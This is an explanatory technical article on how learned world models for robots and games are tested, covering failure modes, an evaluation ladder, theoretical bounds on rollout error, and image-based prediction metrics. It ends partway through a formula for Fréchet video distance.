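# How Learned World Models Are Tested, from Prediction Accuracy to Runtime Monitoring

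## What a learned world model is and how it can fail

A learned world model is a trained system, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change, most often in response to an agent's actions. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing agents use world models to predict the results of actions before taking them. A wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action, so researchers test these models in many ways. They compare predictions with recordings, check whether predicted outcomes change when the actions do, test a controller inside the model and then on real hardware, and look for errors while a machine is running.

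Stated exactly, a world model takes the history hₜ, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, together with a sequence of k actions, and returns a probability distribution over the observations that follow:

P(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | hₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

Each o is an observation, such as a camera image, and each a is an action, such as a motor command. Some models return one best guess instead of a distribution, and many predict something more compact than images. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) accepts object trajectories, contact states and abstract codes as outputs, as long as the system predicts how the world outside it changes. This definition excludes several components that most robots use alongside a world model: the object detector, which describes only the present; the policy, the rule or network that chooses actions; the inverse model,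 which computes the action needed to reach a desired state; and the reward model, which rates how good a state is. An error in any of these can make a robot drop an apple, so a failed task does not by itself show that the world model was wrong.

### From camera image to rollout

A robot arm that picks apples could use a learned world model to predict the results of its movements. Its camera produces a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, which is close to a million numbers. An encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent state. A second network takes the latent state and the next motor command, such as "gripper two centimetres forward", and predicts the latent state a tenth of a second later. The system then feeds this prediction back into the network with the following command to predict the state after that. Thirty of these steps make a three-second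 rollout, in which the gripper reaches the apple, closes, twists and lifts. After the first step, the model works from its own predictions instead of new camera images, so an early error can grow.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built this pipeline for two video games. Their encoder compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicted the next frame's 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory. Its prediction was a blend of several bell curves, so it could represent events with distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding still. A network that predicts only the average of such outcomes can produce states that never occur. An apple's stem, for example, either snaps or holds, but the average of the two is an apple half off its branch. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning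 to Think*, described this as a basic weakness of his own early models, which usually learned only the average in noisy environments.

A pixel model predicts images. An engineer can look at them and see that an apple has passed through a finger, but the network may use much of its capacity on bark texture and shifting light. A latent model predicts only the compressed codes. Planning then takes less computation, and the model can leave out the bark, but nobody can tell from 32 numbers whether the fingers touch the fruit. Control does not require good pictures. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, point to V-JEPA 2, a latent model that supports robot planning without photorealistic frames.

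### What usually happens and what an action causes

A model can score well on recorded data without learning what actions do. If every recorded pick ends with the gripper closing on an apple, a network can ignore the motor commands, predict a closing gripper, and be right nearly every time. It has learned P(future | history), or what usually happens next. A planner needs P(future | history, do(actions)). The do() notation comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the actions from outside rather than taking them from the recording. Yu and colleagues call the first observational prediction and the second interventional prediction.

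A network that takes actions as input can still learn the wrong effects for them. Suppose human operators made the recordings and pulled hard only when they felt the stem give. The camera did not record what they felt, so the data only show that a hard pull nearly always frees the apple. The model may then predict the same result for an apple with a firm stem, where a hard pull would break the branch.

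Tests also differ in who chooses the actions. In an open-loop test, the tester fixes the whole action sequence in advance, such as the thirty commands of a recorded pick, and the model only predicts the results. In a closed-loop test, a policy or planner chooses each action in response to the latest output from the model or the environment. If the predicted gripper slides a little to the left, the policy steers right, and the next prediction starts from a situation that may not occur in any recording. Many world models look strong in open-loop tests but degrade sharply in closed-loop ones, according to Yu and colleagues. They draw the line slightly differently, by whether the model works from a true history or from one it generated itself. A long rollout with fixed actions falls between open-loop and closed-loop because it runs on generated history, but no policy reacts to the errors.

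### From recurrent controllers to video worlds

Motor-control researchers had long used the term "forward models" for models that predict the result of a movement. In the 1980s, researchers began to build such models from feedforward neural networks, which keep no memory from one step to the next. By Schmidhuber's account, his 1990 system was the first to pair a recurrent controller with a recurrent model of its environment. The model learned to predict the controller's inputs, including rewards, from earlier inputs and actions. It then replaced the environment, taking in the controller's actions and supplying its inputs, while gradient descent improved the controller and left the model's weights fixed. Thrun, Möller and Linden also used the term "world model" for a learned network in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990). They optimised plans by gradient descent through a chain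 of copies of that network.

The 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber put the term into wide use. In the racing game, a controller with only 867 adjustable numbers scored 906 on average over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. Without access to the predictive network's memory, it scored 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. The second game was a version of *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller for it entirely inside the model, then moved it to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 time steps; the task required 750. In early attempts, the controller had learned to exploit the model's errors.

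PlaNet and Dreamer extended the latent approach. PlaNet learned latent dynamics from pixels and used them to plan online. Dreamer trained its policy on imagined trajectories in latent space, and a later system, DayDreamer, applied the method to physical robots. Chu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) that methods using such rollouts can match or beat those that learn without a model on Atari games, continuous control and *Minecraft*.

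Meanwhile, video generators became interactive. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presented a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a world a user can move through at 24 frames per second. The model has a visual memory of about one minute and supports a few minutes of consistent interaction. Its successor, Genie 4, added sound (Gangwar, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, 2026). Realism improved, but interaction did not get longer. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, the model supports around a minute of continuous interaction, and details and the permanence of objects can drift as a simulation runs.

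The meaning of "world model" has broadened over time. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may judge a world model by the fidelity of its frames while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by task performance, and the two sets of results cannot be compared.

### What world models are for

In planning, a robot uses the model to predict the outcomes of several candidate action sequences, compares them, and executes the best sequence or its first few steps. The model has to predict correctly how different actions change the outcome and be accurate at the end of the sequence.

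In policy training, the model replaces the orchard. The policy practises on predicted apples, or learns from predicted trajectories that engineers add to its training data. This use is more demanding because the policy changes during training and can reach situations that the model's own training data may not cover. Training also rewards any behaviour the model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

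Policy scoring estimates how well each of several finished policies would perform, so that a laboratory can decide which to test on the real robot arm. Exact success rates are useful, but the correct ranking is often enough.

A world model can also be used to monitor a robot while it works. The monitor can compare the model's predictions with what the camera then shows and raise an alarm when the two differ too much, or it can stop the arm before a predicted collision. A false alarm wastes time and a missed one may wreck the arm, so the model should be tested on how reliably large prediction errors or predicted dangers separate bad cases from good ones. A model that is too coarse for planning can still be useful for monitoring.

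### Nine ways to fail

The apple picker gives one example of each failure:

- Lost detail in perception: the encoder drops the thin stem, so an attached apple and a loose one get the same code.
- Wrong local dynamics: the model predicts that a light tug frees the apple, when in fact the branch bends and holds.
- Drift: the predicted gripper strays a millimetre per step, and after thirty steps it closes beside the fruit.
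- Forgetting what is out of view: the arm passes in front of a second apple, and when the arm moves on, the apple is gone from the prediction.
- Wrong state structure: the model treats a full crate and a crate with one free place as the same state, though the next apple will roll off only one of them.
- Insensitivity to actions: the predicted gripper closes even though the commands keep it open.
- Hallucinated success: the predicted video shows an apple landing in the crate, while the same commands on the real arm close the gripper on air.
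- Errors an optimiser can exploit: training finds a sideways swipe that makes apples jump into the crate, but only inside the model.
- Confidence in unfamiliar situations: after training on dry fruit in daylight, the model assigns 99% to a successful grasp on wet fruit at dusk.

One failure often produces another. If the encoder fails to represent the stem, the model will make wrong predictions about tugging, which may lead it to hallucinate success. A test of the final outcome can detect this failure without showing where it began. Testing the encoder directly can locate the error, but doesn't show whether it affects the outcome.

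Whether a world model's error matters depends on how the model is used. The *Doom* model lost detail and could not keep count of the monsters across the room, but the policy trained inside it still did well in the real game. Roboticists worry more about the opposite case, in which a generated video looks like a success but is wrong about something the task depends on. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may generate a visually plausible future while getting wrong the contact between gripper and object, or whether the action is feasible at all.

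### A ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues reviewed more than sixty works on world models and sorted the measurements used in them into eight levels, ordered by how directly they test whether a model helps an agent make decisions. In the table, "model judge" means a vision-language model that scores a generated video.

| Level | What it asks of the apple-picking model | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
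| L0 Visual plausibility | Do the frames look like real orchard video? | Realism scores, human preference |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Do they match the recording of this pick? | Pixel, perceptual or latent distance |
| L2 Semantic alignment | Does the video show the task in the instruction? | Caption scores, model judges |
| L3 Physical plausibility | Do apples fall when released and stay solid? | Physics questions, depth and contact checks |
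| L4 Action controllability | Does a different command have the correct different effect? | Action-effect tests, trajectory error |
| L5 Reward and outcome fidelity | Does the model predict which picks succeed? | Reward accuracy, calibration, value error |
| L6 Policy evaluation | Does it rank policies as the real arm would? | Correlation, ranking agreement |
| L7 Policy optimisation and planning | Does using it lead to more real apples in the crate? | Gain in real success, exploitability gap |

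For a policy optimised inside the model, the exploitability gap in the last row is the policy's return in the model minus its return in reality.

Tests at L0 to L3 examine the generated artefact. L4 is the first level to test a model on the consequences of chosen actions, and Yu and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for the minimum standard for a decision-making model. L6 compares existing policies, so it provides little evidence about what happens once an optimiser starts searching for weaknesses. L7 does cover that, but a rise in real success may be due as much to the reward model or the optimiser as to the world model.

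A model does not have to do well at one level to do well at the next, and a latent model can be mediocre at L1 but useful at L7. Tests of state structure apply across the levels. Monitoring has no level, since the uses that Yu and colleagues define range from prediction and planning to synthetic data and representation learning but do not include it. Their advice on uncertainty is the closest they come to covering it. They advise that, among cases a model marks as low in uncertainty, the error in its value estimate should stay within a stated bound about as often as claimed.

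Their main criticism is that papers claim more about what a model is good for than the reported tests can show. World4RL and VLA-RFT, two systems that refine robot policies with a learned model, report the policy's final success but evaluate the model itself mainly with image and video metrics. PBench and WorldModelBench score generated video for physics and common sense, but a good score does not establish that a model can rank policies. WorldGym compares policy scores with real success, but it uses fixed policies and so does not test for exploitation.

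The charge of overclaiming is plausible, but its extent is hard to judge because the survey classifies what papers measured without counting how many overclaim. The abstract uses the word "frequently", while the body mostly uses "sometimes". Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page is a mild example from outside the survey. It shows a language model writing a multi-step plan that Genie 4 then renders as a robot simulation, and concludes that this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations". The page describes the work as early and includes no comparison with a real robot arm.

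As a remedy, Yu and colleagues would have each paper declare a "decision contract": the tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions, the time horizon and the intended use. If a leaderboard insists on one number, they suggest

S = G₄ × G₅ × G₆ × (w₄S₄ + w₅S₅ + w₆S₆ + w₇S₇)

where each S on the right is the score at a level, each w a weight, and each G either 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A model that ignores its actions fails G₄ and scores zero, however handsome its video.

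None of this applies to a model meant to generate video. Yu and colleagues concede that visual quality and semantic plausibility are legitimate primary targets for that use, and a Genie world built for someone to explore needs no policy ranking. They also accept that lower-level scores may track usefulness in some domains, and object only to assuming so without checking. Such checks take a lot of work because, to compare two actions exactly, a tester must return the scene to the same state before trying the second. This is easy in a simulator but may be impossible in an orchard, for example, if the first attempt removed the apple from the branch.

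## How prediction errors grow over a rollout

A model can be accurate one step ahead and badly wrong fifty steps ahead, because each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next. Several theorems use the one-step error, which testers can estimate from recorded data, to set an upper limit on the error in a predicted state or in the return, the total reward a policy collects. For long rollouts these limits are often too loose to be useful.

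### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002. It compares a state's true value with the value the model predicts under the same policy. A state's value is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount γ is below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

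Assume that the model's rewards are correct and that, from any state, its predicted probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. If a tug frees the apple 70% of the time and the model predicts 69%, the total variation is 0.01.

A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Write P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the model's:

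V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), splits the error in two:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of one wrong step. The model has misplaced at most ε of the probability, and moving it from the best state to the worst changes the value by at most 1/(1−γ) per unit, so this part is at most γε/(1−γ). The second sum carries all later errors. If D is the largest value error at any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD, which rearranges to

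D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99. Since the return always lies between 0 and 100, the lemma barely limits the return error of a model that places 99% of its probability correctly at every step.

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at each step, until it has misplaced more probability than exists. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead, which is still at least (1−ε)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is

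D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

and gives about 49.7 in the same example. No smaller bound can hold under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In reality the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1, while in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing from then on. For planning, the guarantee is weaker still. The policy that looks best in the model may fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, or about 99.5.

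The maximum error is much smaller for short tasks. For a thirty-step apple-picking task without discounting, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error to about 4 out of a possible 30.

Errors also accumulate when predictions must be exact. If a model has an independent chance ε of a mistake at each step, the chance that a rollout has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) avoids this by using a program that encodes the environment's rules and is checked once. In three test worlds, such programs reproduced all 24 twenty-step rollouts exactly, while a language model that predicted each step anew reproduced none. The method depends on the accepted program being correct. It also requires rules that can be written down exactly, which nobody can do for an environment like an orchard.

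The lemma can also be stated using the average one-step error over the states the policy visits in the real environment, instead of the worst case over all states. Jiang (2024) gives this version in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Model errors in states the policy never visits then don't affect the bound. Jiang describes the resulting growth as linear in the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), whereas *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the lemma's growth quadratic. The descriptions differ mostly because Jiang measures the error relative to the largest possible return, which also grows with the horizon.

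Learned models have a reputation for compounding errors, even though linear growth is the best that most methods can achieve. Jiang suggests this is because the one-step error in practice is of the wrong kind. Engineers often train a model to minimise the squared distance between predicted and real images. A predicted image can be very close to the real one by that measure and still show a state that never occurs, in which case the total variation may be as large as possible.

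### Stable and unstable systems

Total variation is a poor measure for positions and angles. If the gripper is at 10.0 centimetres and the model puts it at 10.1, the total variation is 1, the same as if the model had put it at 50. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and true states.

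Their bound depends on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. The deterministic proof, which *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out for latent models, takes a few lines. Let ε be the largest one-step error and eₖ the error after k steps, starting from e₀ = 0. Each step stretches the old error by at most L and adds at most ε:

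eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

So the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps the sum is

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Hε when L = 1. For ε = 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Steps H | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

With L below 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never passes ε/(1−L), here 0.1. A swinging apple behaves this way, since friction brings it to rest below its branch wherever it started. With L above 1, the earliest errors grow the most. An apple balanced on the rim of the crate will fall in or out depending on a difference too small for the camera to detect. In an unstable system, even a perfect model would make wrong predictions if it started from a slightly wrong state.

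L can describe either the real system or the model. Asadi and colleagues prove the bound for both and use the smaller result. The proof that uses the model's L requires ε to hold at the states the real system visits, where recordings can test it. The other proof requires ε to hold at the states the model predicts, which may not appear in any recording.

The bound is exact for some linear systems but can be very loose elsewhere, because L is the largest stretch anywhere. Contact is a particular problem because a millimetre may make the difference between a grasp and a miss when the fingertips reach the fruit. This makes L very large, even if the arm moves smoothly before and after. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such sharp discontinuities among the reasons long rollouts remain brittle in contact-heavy tasks.

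Theorists have continued to extend the Lipschitz argument. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) carries it over to models whose states are graphs. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, add two complications that matter for training a policy inside a model: the rewards are also learned, and the policy reacts to the predicted states. Let ρ be the largest error of the reward model, M the sensitivity of the reward to the state and action, and K the sensitivity of the policy to the state. For deterministic systems, their bound on the error in the return is

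ρ/(1−γ) + γM(1+K)ε / [(1−γ)(1−γL(1+K))]

The bound holds only if γL(1+K) is below 1. A wrong state now leads to a wrong action, which can push the next state further off, so the maximum factor by which an error is multiplied at each step rises from L to L(1+K). For γ = 0.99 and L = 0.9, a policy with K = 0.1 just satisfies the condition, but one with K = 0.2 does not. The condition is pessimistic because a policy that steers back towards the apple whenever it drifts also has a high K, even though its reactions reduce the error.

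Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 simulated configurations. It held in all of them and was nearly exact in a few, but at the median it was about 29 times too large in one benchmark and 286 times too large in the other. A bound this loose can help researchers decide what to improve, such as the smoothness of the latent space, but they still have to measure how far a particular model drifts.

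### When the policy leaves the data

The error ε measured on the recordings may no longer apply when a new policy reaches situations outside them. For example, if the recordings contain only downward pulls, a model can predict every one perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about a sideways swipe.

Jiang's version of the lemma makes the condition explicit. If every situation the new policy meets appears in the data at least a tenth as often as the policy meets it, the model's average error under that policy is at most ten times its average error on the data. If the policy meets a situation that never appears in the data, no such factor exists, so the lemma doesn't bound the model's error under that policy.

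Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put the change of policy into the bound itself. Let ε be the model's error on data from the old policy and δ the largest total variation between the old and new policies' choices of action. With rewards up to 1, the new policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus

2γ(ε + 2δ)/(1−γ)² + 4δ/(1−γ)

If γ = 0.99 and the policy has changed by only δ = 0.01, then even with ε = 0 the penalty is 400, four times the largest possible return.

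Branched rollouts replace whole episodes simulated in the model with short segments. The algorithm picks a state that the real system has visited, runs the current policy from there inside the model for k steps, and adds the results to the training data. It then starts again from another real state. Errors can therefore grow for only k steps, however long the task is.

At first the theory did not support even this. In the bound for branched rollouts, each further model step subtracts at most δ/(1−γ), because the data depend less on the old policy, but adds (ε + 2δ)/(1−γ) for possible model error. The best choice is therefore always k = 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues suspected that 2δ overstated how fast a model gets worse under a new policy. To test this, they trained a model on one policy's data and measured its error as they continued to improve the policy without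 retraining the model. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

With the measured error ε′ under the new policy in place of ε + 2δ, the penalty simplifies to

2[γᵏδ/(1−γ)² + kε′/(1−γ)]

As k grows, the first term falls and the second rises. A single model step now improves the bound exactly when ε′ < δ, that is, when the model's error is smaller than the amount the policy has changed since the data were collected.

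The resulting algorithm, MBPO, did well on simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, its performance after 300,000 real steps matched that of soft actor-critic, a strong method without a model, after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The policies did not seem to exploit the model's errors, since their returns across the tasks tended to be lower in the model than in the real environment. This may be partly because MBPO uses several networks at once, which also makes errors harder to exploit.

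Using a fixed k assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty. Short rollouts also rely on a learned value function to estimate returns beyond the last step. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a short rollout can be useful without showing that a plan is safe over a long horizon, since the harm may come after the rollout ends.

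Long rollouts may be more workable than the MBPO results suggest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) adds layer normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network, which stops the predicted states from growing out of control. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 test set-ups without layer normalisation, but in none with it. At least some of the compounding that researchers had attributed to long horizons was therefore due to how they built the networks.

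### Accurate models and useful models

Under all these bounds, a small enough error everywhere guarantees good value estimates, but a large error does not imply bad decisions. Suppose a gentle tug frees 60% of apples and a twist frees 70%. A model that predicts 66% for the tug and 64% for the twist is off by only six points on both, yet it picks the tug, which is the worse action. Another model predicts 30% and 40%. It is off by thirty points on both but correctly picks the twist.

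In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap between training a model to predict the next state and wanting it to help earn reward. For 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot, the "half cheetah", they plotted the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions against the reward a planner earned with it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the transitions came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when they were spread over the whole range of states.

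They also used an optimiser to alter a good cart-and-pole model, changing only the last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model can pass a one-step test and still be bad for control, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. The comparison of thousands of models is better evidence on that point, but it covers only two simulated tasks.

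As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. Many other remedies have followed, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into a taxonomy. The problem also affects models of people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) observes that researchers mostly score simulated humans by how closely they match real behaviour, although the simulated humans are meant to help a robot learn.

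A more radical response is to change what counts as a correct model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, the calculation used in the simulation lemma above:

(Tv)(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and R and P depend on the policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that moves every leaf the wrong way may have a huge pixel error, but it can still be value equivalent to the real orchard if it gets the rewards and the average value of the next state right. A planner restricted to those policies and functions then computes the same updates with the model as it would with the real orchard.

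Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 free numbers. Requiring agreement on two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 undetermined. Requiring agreement on ten independent functions instead of five leaves only the true model. A model is therefore value equivalent only for a particular use. If the grower starts to penalise broken branches, a model that was equivalent for counting apples may no longer be good enough.

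Value equivalence matters most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that training for likelihood can then miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one exactly, because it uses capacity on transitions that don't affect the values. In their experiments on two small grid tasks and cart-pole, training for value equivalence generally led to better policies than training for likelihood, especially when capacity was tightly limited.

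They see the same principle behind MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system whose model learns to predict rewards, values and moves without having to reconstruct the board or screen. But when outcomes are random, MuZero's training loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. In an example adapted from Jiang, half of all apple stems are soft and half are tough. Pulling earns 1 on a soft stem, twisting earns 1 on a tough one, and the wrong choice earns 0. The true model draws a stem at random, which often fails to match the stem in the recording, so its expected squared error is 1/2. A false model in which every stem is medium and either action earns 1/2 has an error of only 1/4. But under the false model, the best policy, which looks at the stem and then chooses, appears to earn 1/2 when it actually earns 1.

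*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) traces the fault to an extra variance term. When the model samples its predictions, a simple loss of this family equals the intended loss plus the variance of the predicted values, so training favours models that understate how much outcomes vary. The paper's correction estimates that variance from two or more samples and subtracts it. This fixes the training of the model but not of the value function, for which the paper recommends a separate, standard loss. The paper also proves that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step value estimates in a random environment, although in some experiments a model that represented the randomness still performed better.

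## Checks of perception and short-horizon prediction

Most world models first go through two tests. One checks whether the encoder keeps the details that matter in the current image, and the other measures how closely the model's next few predictions match a recording. Both tests can be run on stored data, without a robot.

### What the encoder keeps

A tester can check an encoder by training a decoder to turn its latent states back into images, then comparing the rebuilt images with the originals. If an apple's stem is missing from a rebuilt image, the encoder may have dropped it.

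The way a model trains can cause such losses. Dreamer's encoder learns by reconstructing images, and Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, found that small or thin objects often failed to reappear in the right place, which they call "object vanishing". The training signal adds up errors over all pixels, so a small object contributes little to the sum. Okada and Taniguchi removed the decoder and instead trained the encoder to tell different images apart. Their agent outperformed Dreamer on five simulated robot tasks in which objects had vanished.

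An object missing from a reconstruction can also mislead a safety monitor. In *ILeSiA* (2024), the monitor raised a false alarm when a reconstruction left out the peg that a robot was picking up. Latent states of 12 numbers often blurred the peg's rotation, while those of 48 or 64 numbers captured more of it, but not every angle.

Testers can add a decoder to a model that has none. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) did this for three latent models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, while keeping the encoders frozen. For two of the models, LeWM and SMWM, the rebuilt images had the right layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects, even with a decoder twice as deep. Images rebuilt from the paper's own model showed the gripper, mug and plate more clearly. A blurred image is only weak evidence that the latent state lacks a detail, because these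 decoders were also trained on pixel error, which gives little weight to small objects.

A linear probe avoids this problem by predicting the fact of interest instead of the image. The tester freezes the encoder, collects images with known labels, such as the apple's position y, and fits

ŷ = Wz + b

where z is the latent state and W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The tester then measures the error on new images. The probe is linear so that it can read only what the latent state already represents in a simple form. A large network might work out the answer by itself. For the same reason, a low score does not prove that the information is missing, since the encoder may store it in a form that a linear map cannot read. Scores also need a baseline. If 95% of the stems in the test images are attached, a probe that always answers "attached" is right 95% of the time.

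Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the model has learned the dynamics, because the network that predicts the next state never runs during the test. If that network returned its input unchanged, the probe would still locate every apple, but the apples would never move in a rollout.

*Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that failed in nearly this way. It combined a frozen image encoder with a learned network that advanced the latent state in time. The decoder rebuilt real frames well from their latent states, but in the pretrained model's rollouts, the object the robot was handling never moved.

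### Distance from a recording

To test prediction, the tester gives the model the start of a held-out recording and its actions, then compares each predicted frame with the real one. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the simplest measures are mean squared error and peak signal-to-noise ratio:

MSE = average of (predicted − real)² over all pixels and colour channels

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

An MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels (dB), and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. A model scores well on both measures by getting the average pixel right.

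The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels. Scores are higher when edges and textures are in the right places, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained image network and measures a weighted distance between their features at several layers. Images that look alike to people get lower scores, which are better, and *SCOPE* (2026) notes that LPIPS matches human perception of blur much better than PSNR or SSIM does.

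Averaging over the whole frame can hide the one error that matters. Suppose a model predicts a frame at 20 dB, with an MSE of 0.01 everywhere, and the apple covers 0.5% of the pixels. Now delete the apple, so that the squared error in those pixels rises to 0.1:

MSE = 0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.01045

When the predicted image omits the apple the robot is meant to pick, the PSNR falls only from 20.0 to 19.8 dB. If a second model also omits the apple but has 10% less error in the leaves, it scores 20.2 dB and ranks above the model that included the apple.

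The way testers average PSNR over frames can change the score considerably. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) computes PSNR for each frame and then takes the mean. If one frame has an MSE of 0.001 and another has 0.1, their PSNRs are 30 dB and 10 dB, and the mean is 20 dB. Averaging the two errors first and then converting to PSNR gives 13 dB for the same predictions.

SSIM can also fail to reveal that an object is missing. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) warns that a model may score well on it by reproducing the static scene, even if it never shows the object that should come back into view. No image metric can detect a hazard that the camera does not record.

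### When several futures are possible

Squared error also rewards the kind of averaged prediction that Schmidhuber saw in his early models. For a pixel whose future value X is uncertain, the expected error of a prediction p is

E[(X − p)²] = Var(X) + (p − E[X])²

This is smallest when p = E[X], the average over the possible futures. Suppose an apple will roll to one of several places in the crate, all equally likely. With the same apple as before and a perfect background, the expected MSE in units of 0.0001 is:

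| Prediction | Two possible places | Three possible places |
|---|---|---|
| A faint apple in every place | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A solid apple in one place | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| No apple | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Predicting faint apples scores best in both cases. With three places, even predicting no apple scores better than predicting one of the outcomes that could occur. Under mean absolute error, the best prediction for three places is no apple at all, because each place is more likely to be empty than to hold the apple.

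Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared ways of retraining their model. On the five hardest recordings, the variant with the lowest absolute pixel error also produced the least motion. Its three largest steps out of 64 accounted for 31–45% of all change between frames, compared with about 10% in the real videos. Choosing by pixel error alone would have favored this variant over the training method the paper recommends, which produced about twice as much motion, even though the difference in error was tiny and the ranges overlapped.

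A tester can instead draw several predictions and score only the closest to the recording. This avoids penalising valid alternatives, but a model can also get full credit for one lucky guess among many bad ones.

A small difference in timing can make a good prediction match the true frames poorly. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) presented GameNGen, a network that simulates the game *Doom* as a person plays it. Given the true past frames, GameNGen predicted the next one with a PSNR of 29.4 dB, about the quality of a heavily compressed JPEG. When it ran on its own output, small differences in movement speed soon separated its video from the recording, so the scores for each frame fell even though the content still resembled the game.

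### Comparing sets of videos

Valevski and colleagues therefore also used Fréchet video distance, or FVD, which compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A pretrained video network called I3D converts each video into a list of 400 numbers. The tester computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

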